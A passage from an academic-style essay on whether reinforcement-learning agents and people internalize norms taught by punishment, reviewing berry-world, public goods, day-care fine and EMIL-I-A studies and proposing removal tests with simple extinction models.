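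*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) borrows Parsons's term "internalization" for online societies of AI agents, but describes it as governance rules becoming agents' behavioural dispositions. This description would fit any agent that has learned to comply, even one that would stop complying as soon as punishment ended.

### Why compliance alone does not reveal its cause

Andrighetto and colleagues describe a driver who at first weighs the time saved by running a red light against the risk of a fine. After reaching the same decision many times, the driver stops weighing and brakes automatically. Other drivers might stop only because of the fine, or because they think drivers should. On an ordinary day all of them stop at every red light, and they differ only when something changes:

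| Change | Driver with a habit | Driver avoiding a fine | Driver who values the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver learns that nobody is enforcing red lights | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| A police officer waves the driver through a red light | May brake anyway | Drives on | Drives on |
| The city adds an unfamiliar stop signal, with no fine | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |

A removal test corresponds to the top row, so it cannot distinguish a habit from valuing the rule.

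Researchers also disagree about whether a habit should count as internalization. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, describes internalization as learning not to think about norms. Andrighetto and colleagues reply that this view ignores the difference between habit and duty, and doesn't explain how a driver can follow a traffic officer's signal instead of the traffic light. But they also treat braking without thinking as a deep form of internalization, as long as the driver can start thinking again when necessary.

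Asking people why they comply may not reveal the real reason. In their 2024 theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues suggest that people may not know their own motives for following implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Researchers cannot ask the berry agents. For these agents, "fear" can only mean a low estimate of the forbidden act's value, and a habit may be the same low estimate after the danger has passed.

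### Compliance in a frozen policy

For a learning agent, these accounts lead to four claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the agent still complies when no punisher is present and its policy is frozen, meaning that it no longer learns. To test this, researchers could freeze the policy, put the agent alone in the berry field and record what share of the berries it eats is forbidden. If the share is as high as for an agent trained without the rule, the claim is false.

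An agent could easily fail this test by learning to avoid the forbidden berry only when a neighbour is close enough to punish it. An agent that passes has learned something about the berry itself, not just about nearby punishers.

Passing the test doesn't show that the agent would keep complying if it discovered that punishment had ended, because its weights can no longer change. Agents whose networks have a memory, like those in the berry study, are a partial exception. They may act differently later in an episode after eating a forbidden berry without being punished, so researchers should compare their early choices with their later ones.

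### Compliance that survives further learning

A stronger claim is that the agent still complies as it keeps learning without sanctions. In psychology, extinction is the fading of a learned response after its consequence stops. If violations rise to the level seen in agents that never faced the rule, extinction is complete and the claim is false. Scott's theory allows for this result because it predicts robust compliance only while some sanctions remain.

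How quickly compliance fades depends on how often the agent tries the forbidden act. Suppose punishment has taught an agent that eating a forbidden berry is worth −20 points, when without punishers it is worth 4. If each unpunished berry closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the estimate after n such berries is

E(n) = 4 − 24 × 0.9ⁿ

Suppose the nearest permitted berry requires a two-step detour, which reduces its value by about 1.6 points, to 2.4. The agent should then start to prefer the forbidden berry after eating 26 of them. This takes 260 encounters if it eats one at every tenth encounter, and 26,000 if it eats one at every thousandth. If it never eats one, it will comply forever. Researchers should therefore report how many unpunished violations an agent has experienced, as well as how long it trained.

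The choice of rule also matters, because an agent that still avoids pink berries may have learned about the poison. A silly rule, which forbids a harmless berry, makes a cleaner test. But an agent has little reason to return to the forbidden berry if an equally good permitted one is just as close. In the formula above, the estimate approaches 4 but never exceeds it, so a learner that picks the option with the highest estimate would keep complying because it loses nothing by choosing the permitted berry.

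### Compliance when violations are safe and profitable

The account by Andrighetto and colleagues implies that an agent that has internalized a norm should keep complying even when it has good evidence that it could gain from a violation. Researchers could test this by making the forbidden berry worth 8 points instead of 4, and making the agent eat several without punishment before letting it choose. If the agent starts violating the norm once it has seen that violations earn more points, it had not internalized the norm. With people, researchers can just announce that punishment is over.

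Few people would obey a rule no matter how much they could gain by breaking it, so it would be more informative to raise the gain in steps and record when the agent first breaks the rule. Researchers should also check that the agent can still learn. In a separate trial, they could make a permitted berry worth 8 points and see whether the agent starts to seek it out. An agent that ignores this berry too has probably just stopped adapting.

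An agent that passes may still expect punishment. If others used to punish one violation in twenty, an agent would escape punishment ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time, so ten unpunished violations would be weak evidence that the punishers had gone. If others had punished nine violations in ten, ten escapes in a row would be almost impossible. Compliance may therefore last longer after unreliable punishment, without the agent valuing the rule more highly.

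Researchers also need to remove the punishers without suggesting that the group has dropped the rule. Otherwise, an agent that had internalized the norm in the sense of Andrighetto and colleagues might reasonably stop complying. People can distinguish "nobody will fine you" from "this is now allowed", but a plain reinforcement learner that knows only its rewards cannot.

### Compliance as a goal

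The strongest claim is that the agent's reward or goals now include compliance itself, which is closest to Parsons's account. This is false of the berry agents by design, because the environment sets their reward and gives them nothing for obeying. Researchers can add a compliance term to the reward, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did by lowering it when an agent breaks a rule, but then they are assuming internalization instead of observing it emerge.

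When nobody wrote down an agent's goals, as with people, researchers have to look for behaviour that a routine could not produce. They could remove punishment, then put a forbidden berry on the agent's usual route, where the agent would eat it by stepping on it. An agent with compliance as a goal should find another route, or even give up some points to block the old one. If it protects its compliance only in situations like those it trained in, the claim that it has internalized the norm looks doubtful. Passing the test still wouldn't show how the goal arose, or whether the agent feels anything like guilt.

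Andrighetto and colleagues expect agents that have internalized a norm to also defend it against violators. In the berry world, punishing violators would be a poor sign of internalization, because agents earn points for it.

### Removing punishment from a public goods game

Fehr and Gächter (1999) ran a removal test with people in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Students in groups of four each received 20 tokens per period and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Some participants played ten periods with punishment and then ten without, and others played them in the reverse order.

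In the periods with punishment, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to assign punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. In groups with fixed membership, people who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received a mean of 6.8 points. Someone who kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed everything would earn 44 tokens, but would have about 14 left after such a punishment. They would earn 32 if they contributed everything too.

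Punishment worked well while it was available. In the last period with punishment, contributions averaged 18.2 tokens in fixed groups and 12.3 in groups that changed every period. In the sessions that began with punishment, the researchers then announced ten periods without it, and contributions dropped immediately. In the changing groups, they fell from about 12 tokens to slightly below 2 within eight periods.

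The immediate drop matters most because people were responding to the announcement itself, before anyone could learn from experience that free-riding was now safe. This is strong evidence that much of their earlier cooperation depended on expected punishment, although participants may also have expected one another to stop contributing.

After playing with punishment, they also contributed no more than newcomers. Fixed groups that had played with punishment first contributed an average of 7.4 tokens over the ten periods without it, while fixed groups that started without punishment contributed 7.6. But contributions in this game usually fall with experience, so a better comparison would be with people who had already played ten periods without punishment. Fehr and Gächter had no groups that played all twenty periods without punishment, so some cooperation may have carried over without showing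 up in this comparison.

People could still have valued cooperating even though contributions later declined. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. If, for example, everyone gives 80 percent of the previous period's average, contributions fall from 12 tokens to about 5 after four periods and 1.3 after ten. The group stops cooperating, although every member would have kept contributing if the others had contributed steadily.

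A test that removes punishment from a whole group can therefore miss some of its members' motives. To find them, researchers could place one person or trained agent among others who are certain to keep complying, and remove only the punishment.

### Fines for late parents

A sanction can also change how people see the rule. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late, and removed it twelve weeks later. The other four never had a fine.

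The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was:

| Centres | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents came late about twice as often under the fine and kept doing so after it ended. The small further rise in the last four weeks was not statistically significant.

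Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and say their data cannot distinguish them. Parents may at first have worried that the centre would do something serious, such as expel the child, if they were late too often. The fine would then have shown them that the worst consequence was mild, and they would still have known this after the fine was removed. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. The fine would have turned it into a service they could buy, and they would have continued to see it that way when the price fell to zero.

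Both explanations fit the same record of late arrivals. In the first, parents had been on time out of caution, so there may have been little internalized compliance to lose. In the second, the fine weakened a norm that parents already followed.

The study shows why researchers need to measure behaviour before sanctions begin. Someone who saw only the last two columns of the table might conclude that the fine had made no difference. The study isn't a removal test of compliance taught by punishment, because the fine never reduced lateness. The berry agents begin without any sense of obligation, so punishment can't displace one. But they weigh the loss from a hit against a possible gain, much as the parents may have done with the fine.

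### Habits of cooperation

People sometimes keep cooperating when they move to situations where it no longer pays. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had 96 people play about 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in one of two environments. In the cooperative one, a pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round together. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 1 point immediately, but could lose 3 points in each of about seven later rounds if the partner stopped cooperating. In the other, the chance was 1 in 8, and defecting gained a player 2 points with an expected later loss of only about 0.4.

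Most players learned to cooperate in the first environment and to defect in the second. They then played several one-shot games with anonymous partners, without feedback between games. In one game, a player divided some money with a stranger who had no say. Players from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7 percent on average, and the others gave 9.5 percent. In an online version with 237 people, the recipients had taken no part in the earlier rounds, and the averages were 27.4 and 16.5 percent.

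This is similar to testing a frozen policy because, without feedback, people had little chance to learn from the results of their choices. It is more demanding in one respect, since they could plainly see that keeping the money was safe. But earlier they had faced the threat that a partner would stop cooperating, not that a third party would punish them. The experiment also had no group without prior training, so it's unclear whether the cooperative environment made people more generous or the other environment made them less so.

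Peysakhovich and Rand argue that the environments changed people's preferences as well as their beliefs about others. In a second experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards someone else. But the effects appeared mainly among people who got at least one answer wrong on a short test of whether they override their first intuition. The 31 people in the first experiment who got every answer right showed no significant difference in generosity. This suggests that the environments created a habit that people can overrule by thinking, although 31 people are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

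The carry-over may also be short-lived. Peysakhovich and Rand point to experiments by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and by Fréchette and Yuksel (2013), in which people kept playing after the rules had changed to make cooperation unprofitable. After the first decision under the new rules, cooperation soon fell to a very low level. Peysakhovich and Rand reply that outside the laboratory people return every day to the environment that taught them to cooperate, which renews the habit. If so, lasting cooperation depends on something close to Scott's condition, that the sanctions never disappear completely.

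## Do trained agents keep complying after the punishers are gone?

Köster and colleagues came closest to testing this in the berry world when they examined trained agents one at a time, with no punisher present. The method comes from laboratory psychology, where researchers present a single stimulus to find out what a person responds to. The agents avoided the forbidden berries even when alone, including the harmless one. But they were not learning during the tests, so we can't tell from the results how long the avoidance would last.

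### Alone with one berry

The researchers saved a copy of every agent at 20 evenly spaced points in training. They put each copy in a small, empty black room with one object in front of it, either a berry or a marked agent. A trial ended when the agent ate the berry or zapped the marked agent, or after 30 steps. They ran each test 20 times and treated longer trials as a sign of avoidance.

Agents trained without rules never learned to avoid the pink berry, but agents trained under the important rule did. Agents that also had the silly rule avoided the harmless forbidden berry too. This is the most informative case, because poison cannot explain why they avoided it. Each agent's tests also included four berries that were neither poisonous nor forbidden, which helps distinguish avoidance of one colour from general slowness.

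The agents could instead have learned to abstain only when a neighbour was close. An agent in the middle of the field sees up to 180 of the 396 squares. If the seven others were scattered at random, it would see nobody about 1 percent of the time, or about 30 percent if it was in a corner. Agents therefore had little experience of being alone, and none of a black room. But eating the berry alone was not safe during training, because a violator stays marked until someone hits it and could lose 35 points when it next met a neighbour.

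Populations whose agents zapped the marked agent more readily early in training also tended to approach the pink berry less readily later. The correlation was −0.86 under the important rule and −0.46 with the silly rule added, though the second correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). This helps explain how agents learned to avoid the berry, but it doesn't show whether they would keep avoiding it without punishment.

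The tests therefore support only the weakest sense of internalization, in which an agent with a frozen policy complies when no punisher is present. Each trial ended as soon as the agent ate the berry, so the agent never experienced what followed an unpunished violation and could not respond to it, even using short-term memory. Trials also lasted at most 30 steps, or 3 percent of a normal episode, so an agent that would have eaten the berry at step 40 looks the same as one that would never have eaten it.

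### What an unpunished berry would teach

A simple model can illustrate what should happen if agents keep learning after the punishers leave. It is not a simulation of the berry agents. An agent repeatedly comes across a forbidden berry and either eats it or skips it. Skipping is worth 0 and the berry is worth 4 points. In the past, others punished the agent 80 percent of the time for eating it, at a loss of 35 points. The agent has therefore learned that eating is worth

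4 − 0.8 × 35 = 4 − 28 = −24

points. Once the punishers have left, every berry eaten brings 4 points, and each one closes a fraction a of the remaining gap between the agent's estimate and 4. After n unpunished tastings, the estimate is

E(n) = 4 − 28(1 − a)ⁿ

The estimated value of eating the berry becomes positive once (1 − a)ⁿ falls below 1/7, where n is the number of tastings. With a = 0.1, the estimate rises from about −0.2 after 18 tastings to about +0.2 after 19, and the agent then starts to prefer eating the berry.

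How long this takes depends on how often the agent tries something it expects to be bad. The agents on Zhao and colleagues' lattice had a learning rate of 0.1 and chose at random in 1 percent of decisions. With two options, half of those random choices, or 0.5 percent of all decisions, would be the option the agent avoids. At that rate, an agent needs about 3,800 encounters with the berry to taste it 19 times. An agent that never explores will keep its estimate of −24 permanently.

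The same calculation for other rates of past punishment gives:

| Past risk of punishment | Starting estimate | Tastings needed | Encounters, if it tastes 1 in 200 | Encounters, if it tastes 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | −3 | 6 | 1,200 | 60,000 |
| 50% | −13.5 | 15 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 80% | −24 | 19 | 3,800 | 190,000 |
| 100% | −31 | 21 | 4,200 | 210,000 |

How long an agent keeps complying depends less on how likely punishment used to be than on how often the agent tastes the berry. Raising the past risk of punishment from 20 to 100 percent makes compliance last three and a half times as long, while tasting the berry a fiftieth as often makes compliance last fifty times as long. An agent may therefore comply for a long time simply because it rarely experiments.

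Economists and psychologists call the underlying bias the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that learners that pursue promising options and avoid unpromising ones correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell proves that the bias remains even if learners sample unpromising options less often instead of avoiding them entirely. In the model above, the agent doesn't correct its mistaken belief about the berry because it avoids the berry.

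It is hard to say how often the berry agents would taste a forbidden berry. They have no fixed exploration rate. Their networks give every action a probability, and Köster and colleagues added a small bonus, with a weight of 0.003, for keeping those probabilities spread out. In a one-choice problem, the best policy under such a bonus picks the worse option with odds of

exp(−Δ/0.003)

where Δ is the difference in value between the options. If the researchers didn't rescale the rewards, a difference of just 0.05 points gives odds of less than one in ten million. The bonus alone would therefore almost never lead an agent to eat a berry it expected to lose 24 points by eating. But training lowers the probability only gradually, and an agent might step on a berry by accident while chasing a neighbour, so some tasting would probably continue.

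If the agents did taste 1 in 200, their compliance could fade much faster than they learned it. An agent that eats 200 berries per episode would come across about eight of a given colour, so 3,800 encounters would take fewer than 500 episodes, compared with a million in the original training. A deep network usually changes its estimates much less after each experience than a = 0.1 implies, so the fading could take far more episodes than this.

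### How the berry world complicates the prediction

The model leaves out the neighbours, but an agent may have learned to avoid the berry more strongly when others are nearby. If so, it could start eating forbidden berries as soon as the punishers were removed, before it had unlearned anything. If the punishers stayed but stopped punishing, it might keep abstaining near them for much longer. We can't determine how much neighbours matter from Köster and colleagues' tests, because each room contained either a berry or another agent, never both.

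Experience with one berry may also affect how an agent values another, since the same network evaluates all of them. Permitted berries should make little difference, because the agent already expects them to be safe and learns mainly from results that differ from its expectations. An unpunished forbidden berry differs greatly from what the agent expects, so it could also change the agent's estimate for the other forbidden colour. If each tasting had half as much effect on the other colour as on its own, an agent that tasted both equally often would need only 13 tastings of each instead of 19. Populations with a silly rule might therefore lose both taboos sooner than the model predicts.

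Compliance could fade even without any tastings. The network keeps changing as it learns other things, and it may gradually lose a response it no longer uses. This may have happened to the CNM's classifiers when free-riders became rare.

Another complication is that violators can't see their own marks. In training, punishment could come at any time after an agent ate a forbidden berry, and the agent couldn't tell whether it was still in danger. After the punishers leave, the agent finds out only gradually that a tasting has gone unpunished, as steps pass without a hit, so it probably learns less from each tasting than the model assumes. An agent that could see its own mark would have much clearer evidence, because it would see that it had been marked for hundreds of steps without being punished.

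Both taboos should fade once the punishers are gone, even the one on the poisonous pink berry, which benefits the agents that obey it. Populations without rules never learned to avoid that berry, so agents trained under the rule probably avoid it because they were punished for eating it rather than because of the poison. They should end up poisoned about as often as if they had never had a rule.

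However, agents that have learned the taboo might discover the poison more easily than beginners. A beginner eats pink berries so often that it is poisoned for most of each episode and has little healthy time for comparison. An agent that has long obeyed the rule is usually healthy, so a single pink berry would noticeably reduce its rewards. Punishment may also have trained its memory to track whether it has recently eaten something pink, and a beginner has not had this training. If the pink taboo outlasted the harmless one, the most likely explanation would be that experienced agents can detect the poison more easily, which would not involve internalizing a norm.

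### What happened when researchers switched incentives off

No published experiment appears to have removed sanctions from a population of deep reinforcement learners and then let the agents keep learning. The closest experiments use either a single deep learner or several agents much simpler than those in the berry world.

In *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), a simulated caregiver rewarded an agent for reaching a green square on a small grid. The agent gained 0.4 points for reaching the square and lost 0.045 for each step forward. It learned to do this well, but when the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, its performance quickly dropped to zero. The same happened in a second task, where the agent had to move a boulder out of another player's path and the caregiver rewarded it only when that player reached the green square. The other player followed a fixed program,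 so only one agent was learning. The researchers then gave the agent an internal substitute for the caregiver's rewards, which an ordinary learner did not develop on its own.

This removal test uses a deep network that keeps learning, but it removes a reward for doing something. An agent that walks to the green square finds out on its next visit that the reward has stopped, and it still loses points by walking there. By contrast, an agent that has learned not to eat a berry may never discover that the punishment has stopped, because it can keep avoiding the berry.

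Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested both kinds of behaviour by altering the rewards of a single deep-learning agent to model psychological disorders. In one task, the agent can take a risky route past lava to a valuable goal or a safe route to a goal worth 15 percent as much. With unaltered rewards, agents chose the risky route 73 percent of the time. A strong penalty for having a threat in view reduced this to zero. In another task, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that gives a shock, and agents learned to take a long detour.

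Prasad then removed the penalty or the shock and continued training. Agents chose the risky route only 20 percent of the time, and the short route also only 20 percent. Both figures are averages over five runs, so each could come from one run in which agents went back to always taking the route and four in which they never took it. By contrast, agents that had learned to linger on a tile or keep returning to a checkpoint for a bonus stopped completely once the bonus ended.

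The agents that kept avoiding a route could still learn to take it. Prasad penalized other copies of these agents for taking the safe alternative and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. This forced them to try the avoided route, and once the penalty was gone they chose it at least 90 percent of the time in both tasks. Offering a reward for reaching the avoided route did not work, because the agents never went there to collect it.

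These results fit the simple model well and suggest that the berry taboo would last longer than the behaviour Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver rewarded. But the penalties came from the environment and did not depend on what other agents had learned. In a population, other agents' behaviour also affects whether it is worth continuing to comply.

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested this with pairs of very simple learners. Each has one adjustable number, θ, that sets its probability of cooperating:

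P(cooperate) = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

A separate planning agent watches the two play and learns to hand out rewards and punishments that make them cooperate. The researchers ran 4,000 episodes with the planner, switched it off and ran another 4,000. They did this for three games, ten times each. The average probability that both players cooperated was:

| Stage | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
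|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After 4,000 episodes with no planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 episodes with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more with the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player could get 4 points instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator. In Stag Hunt, a defector gets only 2 points against a cooperator, so neither player has a reason to change once both cooperate. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do worst if both defect. The final level of cooperation in Chicken varied widely between runs.

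The learners were identical in all three games, so the difference in persistence came from the payoffs. Players in Stag Hunt kept cooperating because it gave them a higher reward, and nothing suggests that they had internalized a rule. Removing the punishers therefore tests for internalization only if an agent can gain by breaking the rule while everyone else obeys it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma runs also show that cooperation can depend on the threat of punishment even when punishment is rare. Once the players had learned to cooperate, the planner stopped rewarding them and relied on punishing defection, which hardly ever happened. The total it handed out levelled off, as if the players no longer needed it, but when Baumann and colleagues switched it off, cooperation almost disappeared. Violations and punishments are also rare late in training in the berry world, so the punishers may look unnecessary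 there when the threat is most effective.

Simulations with simpler adaptive agents can give the opposite impression. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) simulates groups of four playing a public goods game. An agent changes its contribution only after a bad period, by a random amount of at most 0.005 units. Agents that run out of wealth die, and new ones inherit the survivors' traits. To study the effect of punishment, the researchers started groups at contributions of about 50 units and compared those that punish with those that don't.

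In Hetzer and Sornette's model, cooperation decayed within a few thousand periods without punishment but remained stable with it. They write that to destabilize cooperation, they had to add a rule that made agents repeat any change in their contribution that had been followed by a higher return. Under the original rule, an agent that lowered its contribution by the maximum amount every time would still take 10,000 periods to get from 50 to zero. A group of such agents could therefore keep cooperating for a very long time simply because its members adapt slowly.

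The researchers set the high contributions at the start, rather than training the agents to cooperate under punishment and then removing it, so their comparison is also not quite a removal test.

### The missing experiment

A proper removal test would require few changes to the berry world. Researchers could train populations under both rules, as Köster and colleagues did, and then switch the environment to the no-rules condition. Eating a forbidden berry would no longer mark anyone, so the trained punishers would see no marked agents to chase. Enforcement would stop almost immediately, without any agent having to unlearn punishing, and the other agents would still be present.

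All twelve agents would then continue to learn. The main measure would be how much they eat of the harmless forbidden berry. If extinction is complete, this colour should make up about one in 24 of the berries they eat, the same as any other. To find out why compliance lasts or fades, the researchers could make several copies of each trained population and treat them differently:

| Treatment of the copy | What the comparison would reveal |
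|---|---|
| The rule stays in force | How much behaviour changes through further training alone |
| The rule ends and learning continues | How quickly compliance fades |
| The rule ends and learning is off | Whether agents break the rule more without any change to their weights |
| The rule ends and each agent forages alone | How much compliance depends on seeing neighbours |
| The rule ends and agents first have to eat some forbidden berries | Whether compliance lasts only because agents lack evidence |

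The last treatment would follow Prasad's forced exposure. An agent could start some episodes in a narrow corridor with a forbidden berry blocking the way out. In the simple model, eating 50 berries unpunished would raise the estimate from −24 to almost 3.9. If the exposed agents went back to eating the berry freely while the others still avoided it, the others were complying because they had not found out it was safe. If the exposed agents kept avoiding it, a mistaken estimate would not explain why.

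If the simple model is roughly right, cautious and adventurous agents should lose the taboo at very different times but after a similar number of unpunished tastings. Researchers could test this by varying the weight of the exploration bonus.

The test could be short. In a tenth of the original training, each agent would encounter the harmless forbidden berry several hundred thousand times. Even an agent that ate only one in 20,000 would have eaten more than 19 by the end. Using 15 populations per treatment would match the original study.

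How long agents have complied could also affect how long they continue. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulation that tests this for a rewarded action. An agent trains for between 100 and 2,000 trials, choosing between pressing a lever, which gives 1 point half the time, and leisure, which always gives 0.1. The lever then gives nothing for 750 trials, and the simulation measures how often the agent still presses it at the end. In the berry world, researchers could end the rule at different points in training. If agents that had complied for longer needed more unpunished tastings before they stopped complying, this would suggest that practice makes compliance harder to unlearn.

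Another useful test would separate knowing a rule from having a motive to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest varying the strength of sanctions to do this. The CNM would suit such a test better than the berry world because its agents see a public list of who zapped whom. Researchers could let trained agents keep zapping and earning bonuses for zapping with the group, but stop the zaps from freezing anyone or taking away points. The list would still show that the group disapproves of free-riding. If agents then stopped working but kept zapping others who didn't work, they would still know what the group punishes but have no reason of their own to comply.

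## What changes when internalization is built into the agents?

An agent in the berry world or the CNM gains nothing from obeying a rule except that others punish it less. Some other models build in internalization, for example by rewarding compliance itself or by adding a switch that makes agents stop weighing the risk of punishment. Groups that include such agents usually cooperate more, and in one simulation they kept cooperating for a time after punishment had become impossible. But if a designer programmed an agent to value compliance, we can't tell from its behaviour whether punishment alone would have taught it to.

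### An agent that stops weighing the risk

Andrighetto and colleagues turned their theory of internalization into a program called EMIL-I-A. An EMIL-I-A agent has explicit beliefs that a norm exists, that it applies to the agent, and that others punish violations. At first the agent obeys only to avoid punishment. It estimates that risk from what happens to violators around it, and breaks the norm if the estimate is 30 percent or less.

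The agent also tracks the norm's salience, meaning how important and active the norm seems in its group. Salience runs from 0 to 1, and each event pushes it up or down with a different weight:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---:|
| The agent complies | +0.99 |
| The agent violates the norm | −0.99 |
| A neighbour complies | +0.33 |
| A neighbour violates the norm and nobody punishes it | −0.66 |
| A neighbour punishes a violator without explanation | +0.33 |
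| A neighbour punishes a violator and states the norm | +0.99 |

One unpunished violation lowers a norm's salience as much as two neighbours' compliance raises it. Leaving aside the agent's own conduct, salience therefore falls if more than a third of the agent's neighbours break the norm and nobody punishes them or mentions the rule. The agent ignores punishments by neighbours that defected themselves.

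In a later version of EMIL-I-A, an agent internalizes a norm once the norm's salience reaches 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row. It then complies without consulting its estimate of the risk. It still updates the norm's salience, and goes back to weighing costs and benefits if that salience drops to 0 and a competing norm has become more salient. It can also break an internalized norm in an emergency, as a driver might pass a red light to let an ambulance through.

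If punishment stops, an agent that weighs the risk of being punished will defect as soon as its estimate of that risk falls to 30 percent. An agent that has internalized the norm will keep complying until the norm's salience fades. But unpunished violations also reduce salience, so its compliance still depends on enforcement, though more slowly and indirectly. This dependence is closer to Scott's condition that sanctions must never disappear completely than Andrighetto and colleagues' criticism of Scott suggests.

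### What happened when punishment ended

Andrighetto and colleagues tested the first version in populations of 100 agents. The agents met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma and could then punish defectors. Punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 4 from the target. Ten agents were "educators", which started with the norm and sent messages about it. The rest were EMIL-I-A agents and Q-learners. The Q-learners had no representation of norms and chose whichever action had earned them the most.

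In one set of runs, agents could punish only until step 600. Cooperation lasted longer in populations with more EMIL-I-A agents. These agents needed about 600 steps to internalize the norm, so punishment ended at about the time they stopped considering it. Agents with the same beliefs but no internalization switch defected once they thought the risk of punishment had fallen below 30 percent.

In other runs, where punishment gradually became more likely, populations with more EMIL-I-A agents also punished less. Each punishment takes a combined 5 points from the punisher and the punished agent, so these populations lost fewer points to punishment.

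The switch clearly prolonged cooperation, but it's hard to say by how much. Each added EMIL-I-A agent replaced a Q-learner, so the populations that cooperated longest also had the fewest agents ready to exploit them. With fewer defectors, salience also fell more slowly, and the educators' messages may have helped keep it high.

The later version of EMIL-I-A ran in a simulated market where 50 agents needed services from one another. Sharing a service kept an agent busy for a while, and it could not look for what it needed during that time, so agents had a reason to take without sharing. The proportion of successful transactions rose with the number of EMIL-I-A agents, even when conditions changed and they had to replace one sharing norm with another. Punishment remained possible throughout, so these runs don't show whether the agents would have kept sharing without it. They also don't show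 that internalization reduced the amount of punishment.

The Q-learners in this market also never punished anyone, while EMIL-I-A agents punished without considering what they would lose by it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better enforcement rather than internalization. Running the same EMIL-I-A agents with the internalization switch disabled would separate the two effects.

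The Q-learners were also unusually quick to detect a lapse in enforcement, because they chose at random in a quarter of their decisions. In the simple model of the berry taboo, an agent that chose at random 1 percent of the time kept the taboo for about 3,800 encounters, while one that did so 25 percent of the time would keep it for only about 150. A learner that chose at random less often might therefore keep complying for a long time without any special switch.

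Andrighetto and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot account for compliance that is independent of external enforcement. Their simulation does not test this, because they gave only one kind of agent a procedure for disregarding punishment. Punishment also seems not to have been enough to start internalization in the later runs. If no agent knew the norms at the beginning, none ever came to recognize them, however long the simulation ran. When 10 percent of agents knew the norms from the start, the others learned and internalized them.

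### A minority that keeps others cooperating

A group may not need many internalizers. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, simulated groups in which half of all actions go unobserved. Each agent can give up c points to produce b points for its group. The group then divides the total among its members, leaving out any it saw defecting. Agents know how likely they are to be seen in each round, and they cooperate if

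p·b̄ ≥ (1 − π)·c

Here p is the chance of being seen, which varies at random between 0 and 1, and b̄ is the share each member received in the previous round. The propensity to cooperate, π, is 0 for an agent that only calculates its expected payoff and 1 for an agent that always cooperates.

Internalizers gradually raise π towards 1 while most of their group cooperates, and otherwise lower it towards 0. In one version of the model, π moves half of the remaining distance each round. An internalizer whose π is 0 when it joins a cooperative group therefore reaches 0.875 after three rounds, and will then cooperate even when others are very unlikely to see it. Other agents either keep the same π for life or adjust it to increase their own payoff.

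Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and more successful groups displace others. At the start, 2 percent of agents are internalizers. For comparison, Odouard and colleagues also ran the simulations with 2 percent unconditional cooperators instead.

The internalizers never became a majority. Their average share ranged from almost nothing to about a third, and was only about 10 percent where they made the most difference. They raised cooperation when b was roughly 3 to 3.5 times c. In most of these cases, they at least doubled the cooperation beyond the 5 percent due to random mistakes. Most of the increase came from other agents. In one version of the model, cooperation rose even at a ratio of b to c where the internalizers cooperated less than everyone else.

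A rough calculation shows how a few internalizers can have such a large effect. Suppose that c is 1, nobody makes mistakes, a share m of the group always cooperates, and the rest only calculate. The calculators cooperate when their chance of being seen is at least t = 1/b̄, and each member's share is

b̄ = b · [1 − (1 − m)t] / [1 − (1 − m)t²/2]

The numerator is the number of cooperators and the denominator is the number of members who receive a share. If everyone calculates, these equations have a solution only if b is at least 3.41. At 3.25, for example, some agents defect, which reduces the share a defector stands to lose, so more agents defect until cooperation collapses.

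If 10 percent of the group always cooperates, the share stays large enough for about 51 percent of the calculators to cooperate as well. Total cooperation is then about 56 percent, a majority, so internalizers would have reason to continue. Yet each internalizer earns about 0.25 points less per round than a calculator, because calculators defect when they are unlikely to be seen. This helps explain why internalizers stay rare, and why Odouard and colleagues found that their numbers fell when cooperation was high.

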